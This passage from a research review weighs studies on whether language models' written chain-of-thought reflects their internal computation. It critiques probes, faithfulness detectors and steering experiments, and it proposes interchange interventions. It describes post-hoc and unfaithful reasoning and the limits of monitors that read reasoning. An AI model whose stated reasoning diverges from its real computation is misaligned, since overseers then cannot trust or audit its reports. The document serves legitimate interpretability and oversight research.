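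Another difficulty is that the logit lens tracked the correct answer, not the one the model gave. If a model favors a wrong answer throughout and never mentions the right one, both checks come out negative at every step, so the response scores as perfectly aligned even if the model settled on its answer immediately. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found that on exam questions Qwen3-8B got wrong, their probe picked the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%.

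Li and colleagues' better evidence comes from changing the text. When they replaced the text of purely confabulated steps, accuracy barely changed, while replacing other steps lowered it more. They also found that accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut the text off at a confabulated step than at a random one. This comparison is less convincing, because if confabulated steps tend to come late, cutting there leaves more of the reasoning in place.

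A model can also manage without a single step but not without that step and its neighbours. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo-3 models that added numbers in writing. Blocking the finished model's access to a line that used a carry disrupted the sum little more than blocking a random line. Blocking both that line and the one before it, which usually stated the carry, disrupted the sum significantly more than blocking a random pair of lines.

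### Following one concept through the text

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* tracks a concept instead of an answer, with a method called Concept Walk. The model, Qwen 3-4B, had to decide whether requests for music playlists were safe. The researchers averaged its internal states for unsafe requests and for safe ones, and took the difference as a "safety direction". For each reasoning step they then measured

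alignment = cos(average state during the step, safety direction),

which is higher when the state points more towards "unsafe".

They inserted a flawed step about halfway through the reasoning and let the model continue. They called a case "hard" if this changed the final decision and "easy" if it didn't. In hard cases the alignment shifted and stayed shifted for many steps, while in easy cases it shifted briefly and then returned to its earlier course.

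The researchers take this as a sign that the text was part of the computation in hard cases but not in easy ones. But they had already sorted the cases by whether the flawed step changed the outcome. A model that has changed its decision will usually also write different text from then on, and its internal states will reflect that text. The lasting shift is therefore expected after the sorting, and it adds little evidence about whether the steps describe the computation. It does show that the effect of a flawed step can be traced inside the network as well as in the final answer.

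### Detectors of unfaithful text

Other researchers train detectors to judge a whole chain-of-thought from internal states. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, follow its meaning across both layers and written steps. Their method works as follows:

1. Give an open model the question and the finished chain, and record its states at many layers.
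2. Divide the chain into five phases and average the states for each layer and phase.
3. Compare each average with directions that stand for words. These come from a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how a state affects what the model will later write.
4. Use words that distinguished faithful from unfaithful chains for the same question, such as "text", "provided" and "assess".
5. Train a simple classifier on how strongly the words appear, where they appear, and how this changes between layers and phases.

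Averaged over five data sets, the detector scored about 75% with Qwen3-4B and 74% with Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would score 50%.

Four of the data sets come from FaithCoT-Bench, for which experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. The experts had to judge by visible signs, such as an answer that the steps don't support. Their close agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, but it doesn't show that those criteria match what the network computed. The fifth set, BonaFide, contains chains that followed a misleading hint, labelled by whether the text acknowledged the hint. As in other hint tests, these labels measure whether the stated reasoning is complete, not whether the stated steps took place.

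The detector also often uses internal states from a model that didn't write the chain. Wang and colleagues took chains written by several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fed them to Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B. A model's states while reading another model's text can't show how the other model reached its answer. On FaithCoT-Bench, the detector did slightly better with Qwen3-4B, which wrote none of the chains, than with Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote some of them. The detector has probably learned to detect features of the text that the experts also noticed.

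Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, avoid this problem by analysing Llama 3.1 8B, which they say generated the chains they use. For each sentence, they choose a few tokens where the model was uncertain and a different token would have changed what followed. They trace the causes of these tokens in an attribution graph, the kind of diagram that Lindsey and colleagues used for 36 + 59. A second network compresses each graph into a vector, and the vectors form an "internal" map of how the sentences relate. An "external" map represents the written reasoning. The detector finds the best match between the two maps and treats a large remaining distance as a sign of unfaithfulness.

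The method was right 69% to 78% of the time on the four sets from FaithCoT-Bench, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged only the text. But the external map also consists of internal states, averaged over each sentence at one middle layer, so the method compares two readings of the same network and does not check what a sentence claims. Training also reduced the distance for chains that the experts had called faithful and increased it for the others, so a large distance predicts the experts' label and does not independently show that the network followed different steps.

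A detector that reproduced these labels perfectly would also reproduce the experts' mistakes. To test whether such detectors can detect a mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its computation, researchers would need reasoning chains from models whose method they already know.

### From an early answer to a different procedure

Suppose a probe reads 30 from a model's states before the model writes "25 + 144 = 169" in the triangle problem. It is tempting to conclude that the written steps came too late to be the real procedure. But the early 30 has several possible sources:

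- The network had already gone through the same steps internally. The text then describes the right procedure, only later than it happened.
- The network took a shortcut, such as recalling that 5, 12 and 13 go together.
- The network favoured 30 as a likely answer but would have dropped it if the written steps had led elsewhere.
- The states contained enough information for a probe to predict 30, but the network didn't use that information to answer.

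Only the shortcut clearly supports the conclusion. When the written steps confirm a good guess, they still contribute to the final answer, and information that the network doesn't use can't be the procedure that produces that answer.

Han and colleagues add that a probe may detect a word the model is about to write, whether or not it is the answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and read its internal states just before it first mentioned a wrong one. The probe identified the upcoming name 97% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. Detecting upcoming words can't explain every case in which a probe finds the answer early, though. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions, the final answer was much easier to read from its states than the next option mentioned, and it was readable before the text had named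 any option. The model, the questions and the probe all differed, so it is unclear why the results differ.

In Dalton, probes could read carries from Olmo-3's states, but researchers couldn't show that the model used them. Swapping the carry between the two sums in each of 64 pairs gave the predicted answer for only 12.5% of pairs in the finished model. Swapping whole states, a cruder method, never did. The model may not have used the carry, or the swaps may have missed the states that affected its answer.

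Interchange interventions could distinguish between the possible sources of the early 30. A second triangle, with legs 9 and 12, has a third side of 15 and a perimeter of 36. Researchers could copy the internal state representing either number from a run on that triangle into the original run before the written steps begin. They could then make the model answer immediately or let it finish its reasoning.

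| Source of the early 30 | Insert the side 15, force an answer | Insert the answer 36, force an answer | Insert the answer 36, let the model finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same steps, answer settled | 32 | 36 | 36 |
| Shortcut, answer settled | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| Guess that the steps can overrule | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| Readable but unused | 30 or 32 | 30 | 30 |

The 32 is 5 + 12 + 15. The first column of results tests the procedure, and the other two test whether the early answer controls the final one. As with the carry swaps, an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one.

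Boppana and colleagues ran none of these swaps, so their results don't show which source is typical. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's internal states whether it would use an outside tool, before it had written any reasoning. Adjusting the states along a direction associated with this decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. This is good evidence that such a direction can influence both the choice and the reasons given for it.

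But the timing of such an adjustment matters. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar experiment with question answering, in which the researchers kept adjusting the states until the model had finished writing its answer. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the model directly towards certain answer tokens without changing any earlier decision, and they suggest ruling this out by stopping the adjustment before the final answer begins.
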